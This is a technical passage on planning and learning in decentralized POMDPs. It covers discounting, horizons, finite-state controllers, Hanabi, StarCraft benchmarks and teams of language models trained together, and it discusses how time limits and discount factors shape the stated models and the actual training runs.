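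Requiring the agents to have finite memory does not make the problem decidable either. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) notes that the undecidability results for automata carry over to POMDPs with finite-memory policies. An agent needs only finite memory to play a given word and stop, but there is no limit on how long the word may have to be.

### Discounting and truncation

The usual criterion for an endless run is the discounted sum

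$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; b_0,\pi\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a message that gets through ten steps from now counts about a third as much as one that gets through now. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, the discounted sum of rewards cannot exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for the radio stations.

Later rewards count so little that a planner can ignore them from some step on. The rewards after the first $h$ steps add at most

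$$\sum_{t=h}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{\max} = \frac{\gamma^h R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose rewards are never negative, and the planner finds the best policy for the first $h$ steps and lets the agents do anything afterwards. The resulting value is then at most $\gamma^h R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ below the best possible value. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, this gap is at most 0.1 once $0.9^h \le 0.01$, which takes 44 steps. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the gap can be twice as large, and the planner needs 51 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no negative rewards, it needs 688.

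Truncation makes the problem finite, but it is still large. Over 44 steps, a radio station with two possible observations at each step has about 1.8 × 10¹³ histories, and an agent with five, such as a box-pushing robot, has about 10³⁰.

A planner can get as close as it likes to the best discounted value and still be unable to compare that value with 0, because the value may be exactly 0. Suppose the planner tries longer and longer horizons. If the best value is 0.03, the error bound eventually drops below 0.03 and the planner can answer "above 0". If the best value is exactly 0, the range around 0 keeps narrowing, but the planner can never rule out a small positive value, so it can't stop and answer "no".

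For undiscounted rewards, even approximation is impossible in general. Fijalkow proves that no algorithm can always distinguish automata whose best acceptance probability is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1 from automata whose best acceptance probability is at most 1/2. An algorithm that could estimate the best total or average reward to within 0.2 could distinguish them.

| Criterion | Can an algorithm always compare the best value with a threshold? | Can an algorithm always approximate the best value? |
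|---|---|---|
| Total reward, finite horizon | yes | yes |
| Discounted total, no last step | no | yes |
| Undiscounted total, no last step | no | no |
| Average reward per step, no last step | no | no |

### Policies with a fixed number of memory states

Most planners for endless runs give each agent a finite-state controller instead of storing histories. Each memory state, or node, specifies an action, and the observation that follows determines the next node, so the controller can run forever.

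For the tiger problem, six nodes are enough to repeat the best three-step plan forever. The agent needs one node for the first step, two for the second step, depending on which sound it heard, and three for the last step, depending on whether it heard left twice, right twice or one of each. With $\gamma = 0.9$, one round of the plan is worth −2 − 2 × 0.9 + 9.191 × 0.81 = 3.645. A new round starts every three steps, so the total is 3.645/(1 − 0.9³), or about 13.45.

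In general, a planner finds the value of a set of controllers by solving linear equations. If $q$ is the list of the agents' current nodes, $a_q$ the joint action they prescribe and $q'_o$ the list of nodes after joint observation $o$, then

$$V(s,q) = R(s,a_q) + \gamma \sum_{s',o} \Pr(s',o \mid s,a_q)\, V(s',q'_o)$$

There is one equation for each combination of a state and a list of nodes, so two six-node controllers for the tiger problem give 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 equations.

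Randomness can help agents with limited memory, though it never helps agents that remember everything. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2009), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with two states that neither agent can tell apart. The team earns $R$ if both agents play A in the first state or both play B in the second, and otherwise loses $R$. Each success moves the team to the other state. Agents with a single memory node each do best by choosing at random, which succeeds a quarter of the time and earns an average of $-R/2$ per step. If both see the same coin toss, they can always choose the same action and earn 0 on average. With two nodes each and a known starting state, they can alternate between A and B and earn $R$ at every step. Bernstein and colleagues prove that agents can always replace a shared source of randomness with enough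 extra memory.

The best policy for an endless run may need infinitely many nodes. With discounted rewards, though, some finite controllers come as close to the best value as one likes, because a truncated policy is itself a finite-state controller with one node per history. The algorithm in the 2009 paper is guaranteed to find such controllers. In each round, it adds every possible new node and then removes or improves nodes in ways that never lower the value. It stops after round $t$ if $\gamma^{t+1}R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is below the permitted error. Adding every possible node takes a lot of computation. An agent with four actions, five observations and two nodes gets 4 × 2⁵ = 128 new nodes in one round. If the planner removes none, the next round adds about 1.5 × 10¹¹.

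You, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP*, give up that guarantee and improve one agent at a time:

1. Give each agent a starting controller, either a random one or one taken from a solution to the pooled problem.
2. Fix every controller except one. The remaining agent now faces a POMDP, whose state consists of the state of the world, the other agents' nodes and the agent's own latest observation.
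3. Solve this POMDP approximately and turn the solution into a controller.
4. Keep the new controller only if it raises the team's value.
5. Go on to the next agent, and stop once a full round brings no improvement.

With an exact solver and a limit on the number of nodes, the search always ends, because each change raises the value and there are finitely many deterministic controllers of a given size. It ends in a Nash equilibrium, which may not be the best joint policy. The table compares the method's best result for each problem with the near-optimal result of Dibangoye and colleagues' occupancy-state planner, at a discount factor of 0.9.

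| Problem | Value with controllers | Nodes per agent | Time | Value with occupancy states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 13.44 | 6 and 6 | 201 s | 13.448 | 154 s |
| Recycling robots | 31.62 | 2 and 2 | 3 s | 31.929 | 3 s |
| Meeting on a 3-by-3 grid | 5.81 | 8 and 10 | 2 s | 5.802 | 67 s |
| Box pushing | 220.25 | 250 and 408 | 963 s | 224.43 | 1,715 s |
| Mars rovers | 26.91 | 125 and 183 | 122 s | 26.94 | 74 s |

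The result depends heavily on the starting controllers. In the tiger problem, single runs from random controllers averaged −35.47, while starting from the pooled solution led to 13.44. In the recycling problem, random starts did better, with single runs averaging 30.60 compared with at most 26.57 from the pooled solution. The result in the table is the average over ten experiments that each kept the best of 100 random starts.

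### Why one agent can ignore the clock

For a single agent that sees the state, an endless run makes the policy simpler. Suppose a station has the channel to itself and earns 1 per step. Installing a better antenna takes one step and gives a reward of −3, after which the station earns 2 per step. With $n$ steps left, installing the antenna yields $-3 + 2(n-1)$ and not installing it yields $n$, so the station should install it only if more than five steps remain. If the run never ends and $\gamma = 0.9$, installing it yields −3 + 0.9 × 20 = 15 and never installing it yields 10, so the station should install it whatever the step number.

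This is true of every discounted MDP. After each step, the agent again has an endless run ahead of it, with the same rewards and probabilities. Its best action therefore depends only on the state, and one equation replaces the separate ones for each step:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\Big]$$

A single agent with a POMDP can also ignore the time step, as long as it keeps track of its belief. Its planner has a better test for when to stop, because the largest difference between the value functions from two successive rounds limits how far the latest one is from the best value. Bernstein and colleagues had no such test for teams in 2009 and had to rely on the discount factor and the number of rounds.

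Recent work on finite horizons shows another way in which planning can be easier for a single agent than for a team. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) studies problems in which a guess based on the current observation alone is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state. For the trash can sensor, which is right 80% of the time, $\rho$ is 0.8, and the probability that the last three readings were all wrong is 0.2³ = 0.008. A planner can therefore approximate the belief from recent actions and observations, together with probabilities for how long ago the last correct guess was. For any fixed $\rho$, this method finds in quasi-polynomial time a policy within a chosen error of the best one. The result would also apply to a team that pooled its observations, but not to separate agents, who may guess the state well and still not know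 what their partners will do.

Time also plays a different role in a team, because all agents can see the clock. Two stations that cannot talk can take turns if one sends on odd steps and the other on even steps. With controllers, they have to use nodes to count the steps. The schedule in which station 2 sends once every 29 steps takes 29 nodes per station, although neither station uses its observations.

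Mahajan (2010), in *Optimal transmission policies for two-user multiple access broadcast using dynamic team theory*, studies a version in which the stations have better information. Each station sees its own buffer, and both learn for certain whether a message got through. A station can then work out what its partner did. For example, if its message did not get through, its partner must have sent one too. The stations' past actions become common information, and a coordinator with only this information needs to track just two numbers, the probabilities $b_1$ and $b_2$ that each buffer is full.

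At each step, the coordinator tells one or both stations to send if they have a message. If messages arrive at station $i$ with probability $p_i$, a buffer that is full with probability $b_i$ and does not send is full with probability $b_i^+ = 1-(1-p_i)(1-b_i)$ at the next step. With a finite horizon, the best value at step $t$ is the largest of three numbers:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{station 1 sends:}\quad & b_1 + V_{t+1}(p_1,\, b_2^+)\\
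\text{station 2 sends:}\quad & b_2 + V_{t+1}(b_1^+,\, p_2)\\
\text{both send:}\quad & b_1 + b_2 - 2b_1b_2 + b_1b_2\,V_{t+1}(1,1) + (1-b_1b_2)\,V_{t+1}(p_1,p_2)
\end{aligned}$$

For an endless run, Mahajan shows that the coordinator can use the same rule at every step, with the two probabilities indicating whose turn it is. When messages arrive at each station with the same probability $p$, Mahajan solves the problem exactly for the average reward. If $p$ is above about 0.347, the stations should take turns, which gets $1-(1-p)^2$ messages through per step. If $p$ is lower, both should send whenever they have a message. After a collision, both know that both buffers are full, so they send one after the other. At $p = 0.2$, this gets 0.376 messages through per step, compared with 0.36 for taking turns. Earlier numerical planners usually ran out of memory after four or five steps of the channel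 problem.

### What a fixed horizon costs

With a fixed horizon, policies have to depend on the step, and the agents' behavior changes as the end approaches. Take Mahajan's channel with $p = 0.4$, at a point where each buffer is full with probability 0.4. With one step left, both stations should send whatever they have, which gets 0.48 messages through on average, compared with 0.4 if only one may send. With two steps left, it is still slightly better for both to send, with an average of 1.043 messages over the two steps compared with 1.04. With three or more steps left, only one station should send, because the other's buffer is then more likely to be full at the next step. If the real channel keeps running, the stations have no reason to change their behavior at the end of the horizon.

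A wrong horizon can have a much larger effect than this. If the station that can buy an antenna planned five steps at a time, it would never buy the antenna, and over 100 steps it would earn 100 instead of 195.

Sometimes the horizon is a real feature of the task, such as a deadline or a limited battery. If the task may finish earlier, the modeler can add an end state that the process never leaves and in which every reward is 0. The horizon is then only an upper limit on the number of steps. If the tiger agents could enter such a state without a penalty, a fourth step would no longer lower their best total. But an end state does not replace the horizon. The planning problem in the undecidability proof also has an end state, which the agent enters with "stop", and the problem is undecidable because there is no limit on how late the agent may stop.

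If the length of the run is uncertain but the probability of each length is known, the planner can multiply the reward at each step by the probability that the run reaches that step. Suppose the channel in the 2004 example is equally likely to stay open for three or four steps. Over exactly four steps, the orders 1, 2, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 2, 1 both get 3.89 messages through on average. When the fourth step is given half weight, the first order is better, with an average of 3.44 messages against 3.395.

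Discounting has the same interpretation. If the run ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, it reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the run lasts ten steps on average. The agents no longer change their behavior near the end, because they never know when the end is near. But the run has no maximum length, so exact planning is undecidable again.

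A modeler who has no good estimate of these probabilities can treat each possible length as a separate environment and look for the policy with the best worst-case result across them. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* studies such problems for a single agent. They are PSPACE-complete, like ordinary POMDPs with a finite horizon, but the best policy may have to randomize. With $n$ environments, a random choice among at most $n$ deterministic policies is enough.

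Another remedy is to plan for a limited number of steps, carry out the first few and then plan again. A single agent can do this easily by starting each new plan from its current belief. In a team, each agent has a different history, and if each planned from its own, their plans might not fit together. They can instead start from the occupancy state, which doesn't depend on what anyone has observed. If the agents compute it in the same way and break ties by the same rule, they get the same new joint policy without exchanging messages. But in a long run they have to merge or drop histories to keep the occupancy state manageable.

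## Hanabi, StarCraft and language-model teams: learning in episodes

A planner needs the model's probabilities. For a card game or a battle in a video game, the full tables of these probabilities would be too long to write down, but a computer can play the game millions of times, so agents can learn by trial and error. They begin with roughly random policies, play an episode from start to finish, and adjust their policies according to the rewards.

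### Training together, acting apart

Many learning methods estimate $Q(\theta,a)$, the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ after history $\theta$ and acts well from then on. There are usually too many histories for a table, so a neural network computes the estimate. After each step, the learner moves the estimate towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\theta',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step and $\theta'$ is the history with the new action and observation added. Correcting one estimate with another in this way is called bootstrapping. No reward follows the last step of an episode, so the target for that step is just $r$.

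A team can learn in three ways, all of which *Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2022) applies to robots. In the first, each agent learns alone while its partners' policies keep changing. In the second, one central learner controls all the agents, which must then share their observations whenever they act. In the third, centralized training for decentralized execution, the learner can read the true state and every agent's history in a simulator, but it still produces an ordinary joint policy for a Dec-POMDP.

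Value decomposition, a popular method of this kind, learns one value for the whole team and one for each agent. According to Xu and colleagues, it requires that the agents' individually best actions together form the best joint action, so that each agent can later choose alone. VDN ensures this by adding up the agents' values to get the team's value. QMIX allows any combination in which the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises.

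This restriction excludes some simple problems. When the heavy trash can is full, the outcome is worth 10 to the team if both robots lift, −5 if only one does and 0 if both wait. If lifting had the higher individual value for the first robot, lifting would have to be at least as good for the team as waiting when the partner waits, but it is worth −5 and waiting is worth 0. If waiting had the higher individual value, it would have to be at least as good as lifting when the partner lifts, but it is worth −5 and lifting is worth 10. So neither method can represent these values exactly. VDN's best approximation depends on what the robots do during training. If each lifts less than a quarter of the time, independently of the other, the fitted values favor waiting.

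Most value decomposition methods also need the true state during training. Xu and colleagues' method instead reconstructs a state from the agents' past observations. In their StarCraft tests, it performed nearly as well as methods that used a hand-designed state, and sometimes better.

### Hanabi: a game that ends by its own rules

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a test for learning agents. The deck has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players try to build a stack for each color, from 1 up to 5. Written as a Dec-POMDP, the game consists of:

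- $D$: two to five players.
- $S$: all hands, the order of the remaining deck, the stacks, the discards, the hint tokens and lives left, whose turn it is and, once the deck is empty, how many turns remain.
- $A_i$: play a card, discard a card, or tell another player which of their cards have a certain color or number. Agents in a Dec-POMDP all act at once, so the players who are not on turn need an extra action that does nothing.
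- $T$: the rules. A hint uses up one of eight tokens, and a discard recovers one. Playing a card that doesn't fit costs one of three lives. After playing or discarding, the player draws a new card.
- $R$: 1 for each card added to a stack. If the team loses its third life, it also loses all its points.
- $\Omega_i$ and $O$: each player sees the other hands, the stacks, the discards, the tokens, the lives and every move, including what each hint reveals.
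- $h$: the largest possible number of turns.
- $b_0$: a random shuffle and deal.

The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team has lost three lives, or when someone has drawn the last card and every player has had one more turn. These rules limit the game's length, so no separate step limit is necessary. With two players, 40 cards remain after the deal. The longest possible game has 40 turns in which a player draws a card, 47 hints before the deck runs out and two final turns, so $h = 89$.

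Even if the players pooled everything they saw, they wouldn't know the state. They would know every hand, and by elimination which cards were still in the deck, but not their order. If a red 5 and a white 1 are left, either could come next.

Bard and colleagues nevertheless call Hanabi a decentralized MDP because the players "jointly observe the full state of the game". That is correct if the state leaves out the order of the deck and each draw is modeled as a random event, because the players' pooled views then identify the state. Modeling the game this way doesn't change the probabilities of what the players may see. So whether the players jointly observe the state depends on how the modeler defines it. The best achievable score is the same either way, and the players face the same difficulty because they can't pool their views.

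Players can give at most 29 hints in a perfect game, which is too few to tell each other the color and number of all 25 cards they need to play. Good teams therefore use conventions that let a hint convey more than it literally states. If a player points out a single red card when a red 1 could be played, the partner can infer that the card is a 1, because there would otherwise be little reason to give the hint.

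A program called HatBot takes this much further, using one hint to tell all four partners in a five-player game what to do. Each partner has four cards to play or discard, which makes eight possible recommendations, numbered 0 to 7. There are also eight kinds of hint, since a player can name a color or a number to any of four partners. Suppose the right recommendations for the four partners are 3, 6, 0 and 5. Their sum is 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8, so the player gives hint number 6. The first partner sees the other three hands, works out that their recommendations are 6, 0 and 5, and finds that only 3 gives the right remainder. The other partners work out their own recommendations the same way.

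The table gives the average scores that Bard and colleagues report, out of 25:

| Program | How it plays | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | hand-written rules | 22.99 | 20.25 |
| WTFWThat | hand-written code similar to HatBot's | 19.45 | 24.89 |
| Rainbow | learned from 100 million turns | 20.64 | 15.26 |
| ACHA | learned from 20 billion turns | 22.73 | 16.80 |
| BAD | learned, with a shared belief | 23.92 | not tested |

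Most of the learners did worse than the best hand-written program, although ACHA's training took an estimated 100 years of processor time. The exception was BAD, which tracks what all players can infer about the cards from each other's moves, much like the imaginary coordinator who sees only common information. It got a perfect score in 58.6% of games.

Learned conventions also failed with unfamiliar partners. In one run of ACHA, naming a color meant that the partner could discard the fourth card, while in another it indicated which card to play. Players from separate runs scored at least 20 with copies of themselves but far less with each other, and some pairs scored close to zero. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) uses Hanabi to test language models, including in mixed teams.

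### StarCraft: a fight with a step limit

Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, built a set of 14 battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each unit of one army is a separate agent, and the game's own program controls the enemy. Their tuple is $\langle S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, \gamma \rangle$:

- $S$: the positions, types and health of all units, with details such as how soon each allied unit can attack again. The learner can use it during training, but the agents never see it.
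- $U$: move in one of four directions, attack a particular enemy within range, or stop. Healing units heal allies instead of attacking. Depending on the battle, an agent has between 7 and 70 actions.
- $P$: the transition probabilities, which come from the game itself.
- $r$: a common reward for damage to the enemy, with bonuses for kills and for winning. *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022) gives the bonuses as 10 per kill and 200 for a win.
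- $Z$ and $O$: each agent sees units up to a distance of 9, and the terrain close by. It can't tell whether an ally that is out of sight is far away or dead.
- $n$: the number of agents, from 2 to 27.
- $\gamma$: a discount factor below 1.

The tuple has no horizon, and the stated goal is to maximize an infinite discounted sum of rewards. In practice, an episode ends when one army is dead or when the battle reaches its step limit, which counts as a defeat.

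In the original tests, QMIX won over 95% of its games on each of the five easiest maps. Agents that learned separate $Q$ values did poorly on four of them, and so did COMA, even though it uses central information during training. In later work, agents that learned independently with a different method did well.

### Policies that see only the clock

By 2022, the best methods won nearly every game on most of the maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much the agents needed to observe to do this. They trained some policies whose only inputs were the agent's identity and the step number, so each agent could learn only an open-loop plan. They compared these with policies that also received the usual observations. Both kinds could use the true state during training. They trained policies with QMIX and with MAPPO, another strong method, but trained open-loop QMIX only on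 maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

| Map | Result without observations |
|---|---|
| Four maps with identical armies on both sides | MAPPO did as well as with observations |
| 8 marines against 9, and 27 against 30 | high win rates, but clearly lower than with observations |
| 2 large walkers against 64 small attackers | MAPPO learned nothing, but QMIX did well |
| Four maps with a stronger or larger enemy army | neither method learned a good policy |

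These policies can succeed because the armies start the same way every time and little in the fight is random. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the delay between a unit's shots varies at random, so the battles aren't fully deterministic. But on many maps, this variation has too little effect to spoil a memorized sequence of moves.

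Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict a trained QMIX team's values after hiding every feature of the state and observations. The typical error was 5–10% of the average value for most of an episode and peaked at about 15%. This is weaker evidence than the policies' win rates. Two actions may differ in value by less than 10%, so a good prediction of the value doesn't necessarily reveal the best action.

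The original benchmark is partially observed by definition, since no agent sees the whole map, but the missing information may not matter. If the starting state is fixed and nothing afterwards is random, the best plan needs no observations, as with robots on a grid that start in known cells and never fail to move. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent sees something that another needs for its decisions and can't find out or infer by itself. The original maps have little of this, because allies see mostly the same things.

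A map doesn't require observations if any open-loop policy wins on it, so a loss by one such policy doesn't prove that observations are needed. On the map with 64 attackers, MAPPO's failure alone would have suggested that observations were essential, but QMIX succeeded without them.

The second version of the benchmark, SMACv2, randomizes unit types and starting positions in each episode and gives units more realistic sight and attack ranges. With these changes, open-loop policies failed on every map. QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their games when the armies were the same size, but very few when 20 units faced 23. MAPPO did almost exactly as well as a version without access to the central state.

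Random starts make observations necessary, but each agent might still see everything it needs. Ellis and colleagues added a harder test in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it, and each of the others can see it only with probability $p$. With six agents against five enemies, the teams came close to solving some maps at $p = 1$, but did poorly at $p = 0$ and hardly better at $p = 0.5$.

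Hiding the enemies made little difference in the test until the researchers removed each agent's list of the enemies it could attack. An agent's list of permitted actions can reveal part of the state, so a modeler has to count it as an observation.

### Teams of language models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of language models to write text and computer programs together. Their tuple is $\langle I, S, \{O_i\}, \{A_i\}, R, T, H \rangle$:

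- $I$: the language models.
- $S$: a part that the reward can depend on, such as the condition of external software, and a part that it can't, such as what the user is thinking.
- $O_i$: the prompts that agent $i$ receives.
- $A_i$: its possible responses. One complete response is one action.
- $R$: a common reward for all the responses together, from fixed rules or a separate model.
- $T$: the transition function, which covers changes in the user and the software.
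- $H$: the maximum number of turns.

The tuple has no starting distribution, but each episode starts with a task from a dataset. The episode ends when the agents complete the task or reach the turn limit.

The researchers could instead have treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action. Two turns with 200 tokens each would then take 400 steps. With whole responses as actions, they take two steps, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1000}$ different 200-token responses, each a possible action.

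To train the agents, Liu and colleagues have them answer the same task several times and compare the results. If $R^{(g)}$ is the total reward from the current turn onwards in attempt $g$ of $G$, its advantage is

$$A^{(g)} = R^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R^{(k)}$$

For example, if four attempts earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, their average is 0.5 and their advantages are 0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. Every agent becomes more likely to repeat its response from the first attempt and less likely to repeat those from the last two. The shared total is the only central information used in training. Many other methods train a critic, a separate network that estimates values from everything the agents see. According to *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), this takes a lot of computation and is unstable for language models. But Liu and colleagues have since explored the approach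 in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*.

A shared total gives an agent the same credit whether it helped or not. In one program, the helper's function failed on some inputs, and the other agent's backup code solved the problem. Both agents would still receive the same advantage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes work in which training of this kind was unstable until researchers normalized the advantages separately for each agent.

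Liu and colleagues prefer a common reward because separate rewards can lead agents to a poor equilibrium. In their example, a team earns 10 if both agents choose the first action, 7 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Suppose the agents split the 10 equally, but split the 7 so that the agent that chose the second action gets 6 and its partner gets 1. When its partner chooses the first action, each agent then does better by choosing the second, which earns it 6 instead of 5. The team ends up with 7, or with 6 on average if the agents randomize. A common reward removes this conflict, though learners can still get stuck at a poor equilibrium.

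In the writing tests, each agent gave one response, so the horizon was one step. In the first test, one agent wrote a short summary of an online post and the other wrote a longer one. Both saw the whole post, which left little of the task hidden, but neither knew what the other would write.

After training, the pair earned 94.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 23.2% for the same two models before training and 36.7% for a single model of about the same total size. It also produced text about three times as fast as the single model. But the reward measured only the lengths of the summaries, the words they shared and their use of transition words, not their accuracy. The scores therefore mainly show that the agents learned to coordinate their formats.

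The coding tests are more informative because they ran the programs. One agent wrote a helper function, and the other wrote the main function without seeing the helper. In the two-turn version, the agents received error reports after their first attempt and could revise their code. The table gives the percentage of tests the programs passed on HumanEval, a standard set of problems, and on a set that Liu and colleagues chose because its problems are easier to divide.

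| Team | HumanEval | Problems chosen for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| One larger model | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| One larger model, trained | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two models, untrained | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Two models, untrained, second sees the first's code | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| Two models, trained, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Two models, trained, two turns | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Training clearly helped the pairs, but how they compare with the larger model is less clear. With one turn, the trained pair did worse than the larger model on HumanEval and better on the problems chosen for cooperation. With two turns it did better on both, but it had error reports and a second attempt, which the larger model didn't have.

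Other researchers have since modeled teams of language models as Dec-POMDPs. Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, combine a Dec-POMDP with centralized training and report a 74.6% pass rate on coding tests. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls the Dec-POMDP the typical way to formalize joint training of such teams. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) uses a tuple with both a horizon and a discount factor, and treats messages between agents as part of their actions. The tuple also includes the length of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If an agent's history exceeds this length, its policy can no longer use all of it.

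The assumption that all agents act at the same moment doesn't fit every team. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, each agent chooses a course of action that lasts several steps and, when it ends, picks a new one while its teammates continue with theirs. Choosing which agents take part can also be part of the problem. *History Matters* (2026) points out that Liu and colleagues train what the agents write but fix in advance which agents take part, and it studies how to learn which agent to call on.

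### Two kinds of time limit

A step limit can be part of the task, like a deadline, or a way to restart training often enough that the agents see varied situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) show in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that learners have to treat the two cases differently.

If the time limit is part of the task, an agent must be able to tell how much time is left. In one published example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. After jumping, it loses 1 at every further step. If an episode lasts ten steps, the agent should jump at the last one and earn 1. An agent that can't tell the steps apart does best by never jumping, which earns it 0.

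In a Dec-POMDP, an agent that remembers its whole history can count the steps, so it can work out how much time remains if every episode has the same step limit. If the limit varies, or the agent has too little memory to count, the modeler should include the remaining time in the agent's observations.

If the limit is only a training convenience, the learner must not treat the cut-off as a true end. Suppose a radio station earns 1 at every step forever and $\gamma = 0.99$, so the correct value is 100. At the cut-off, the two possible targets are:

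$$\begin{aligned}
\text{treated as a true end:}\quad & 1\\
\text{treated as an interruption:}\quad & 1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100
\end{aligned}$$

The first target also distorts the value of earlier steps. If episodes last 50 steps and the learner can't tell the steps apart, one target in 50 is 1 and the others are $1 + 0.99V$, where $V$ is the current value estimate. The estimate then settles at the solution of $V = 1 + 0.98 \times 0.99V$, which is about 33.6 instead of 100.

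Pardo and colleagues tested both remedies on simulated robots. A one-legged robot that received the remaining time as an input learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have made it fall if the run had continued. To train the robot to keep going, the researchers had the learner bootstrap at the cut-off. After training in episodes of 200 steps, it could hop for at least a million steps.

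They also tried a small grid with rewards of 50 and 20 in opposite corners, a penalty of 1 per move, and episodes of three steps. An agent that knew the time went to the nearest reward if it could get there, and otherwise stayed put. When the learner treated the limit as an interruption, the agent always headed for the reward of 50. Without either remedy, the agent headed for the nearest reward even when it had too little time to reach it, which is wrong for both versions of the task.

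### The stated tuple and the actual runs

The three cases differ in how well the stated model matches what the researchers ran:

| Case | Horizon in the tuple | Discount in the tuple | What ends an episode | Discount in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | no tuple given | no tuple given | the rules | 0.99 for Rainbow |
| First StarCraft challenge | none | below 1 | the death of an army, or a step limit | 0.99 |
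| Coding with language models | turn limit | none | completion, or the turn limit | 1.0 with two turns |

The finite horizon in Liu and colleagues' tuple matches their two-turn runs. They add up the actual rewards until the turn limit and don't bootstrap, so there is no estimate of later rewards for the cut-off to distort. An agent can also tell which turn it is from its history. But the training optimizes the team for that number of turns, so if real users continue the conversation, the agents won't have learned to prepare for the extra turns.

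Hanabi's official score is a plain sum, while Rainbow learns from discounted rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a card played 60 turns from now counts about 55% as much as one played now. This could lead a learner to score early even when waiting would give a higher final score.

The StarCraft tuple differs most from how its experiments are run. Running out of time counts as a defeat, so the time limit is part of the task, and the agents should know how close it is. Neither the observations nor the state that Samvelyan and colleagues list includes the time. Their agents can count steps because their networks have memory, but any part of the learner that uses only the state can't distinguish a position with one step left from the same position with 50 steps left. Ellis and colleagues add the step number to the observations in their comparison, although their tuple also has a discount factor and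 no horizon.

An infinite discounted sum can still describe such a battle correctly if the modeler includes the step number in the state and adds an end state for when time runs out. But the discount changes the goal. Samvelyan and colleagues judge teams by how often they win, while the discount makes later wins count for less in training. A bonus of 200 for a win 100 steps away counts as about 73. On one of their maps, the agents have to lead the enemy around for at least 100 steps, so the discount greatly reduces the reward for the tactic they need.
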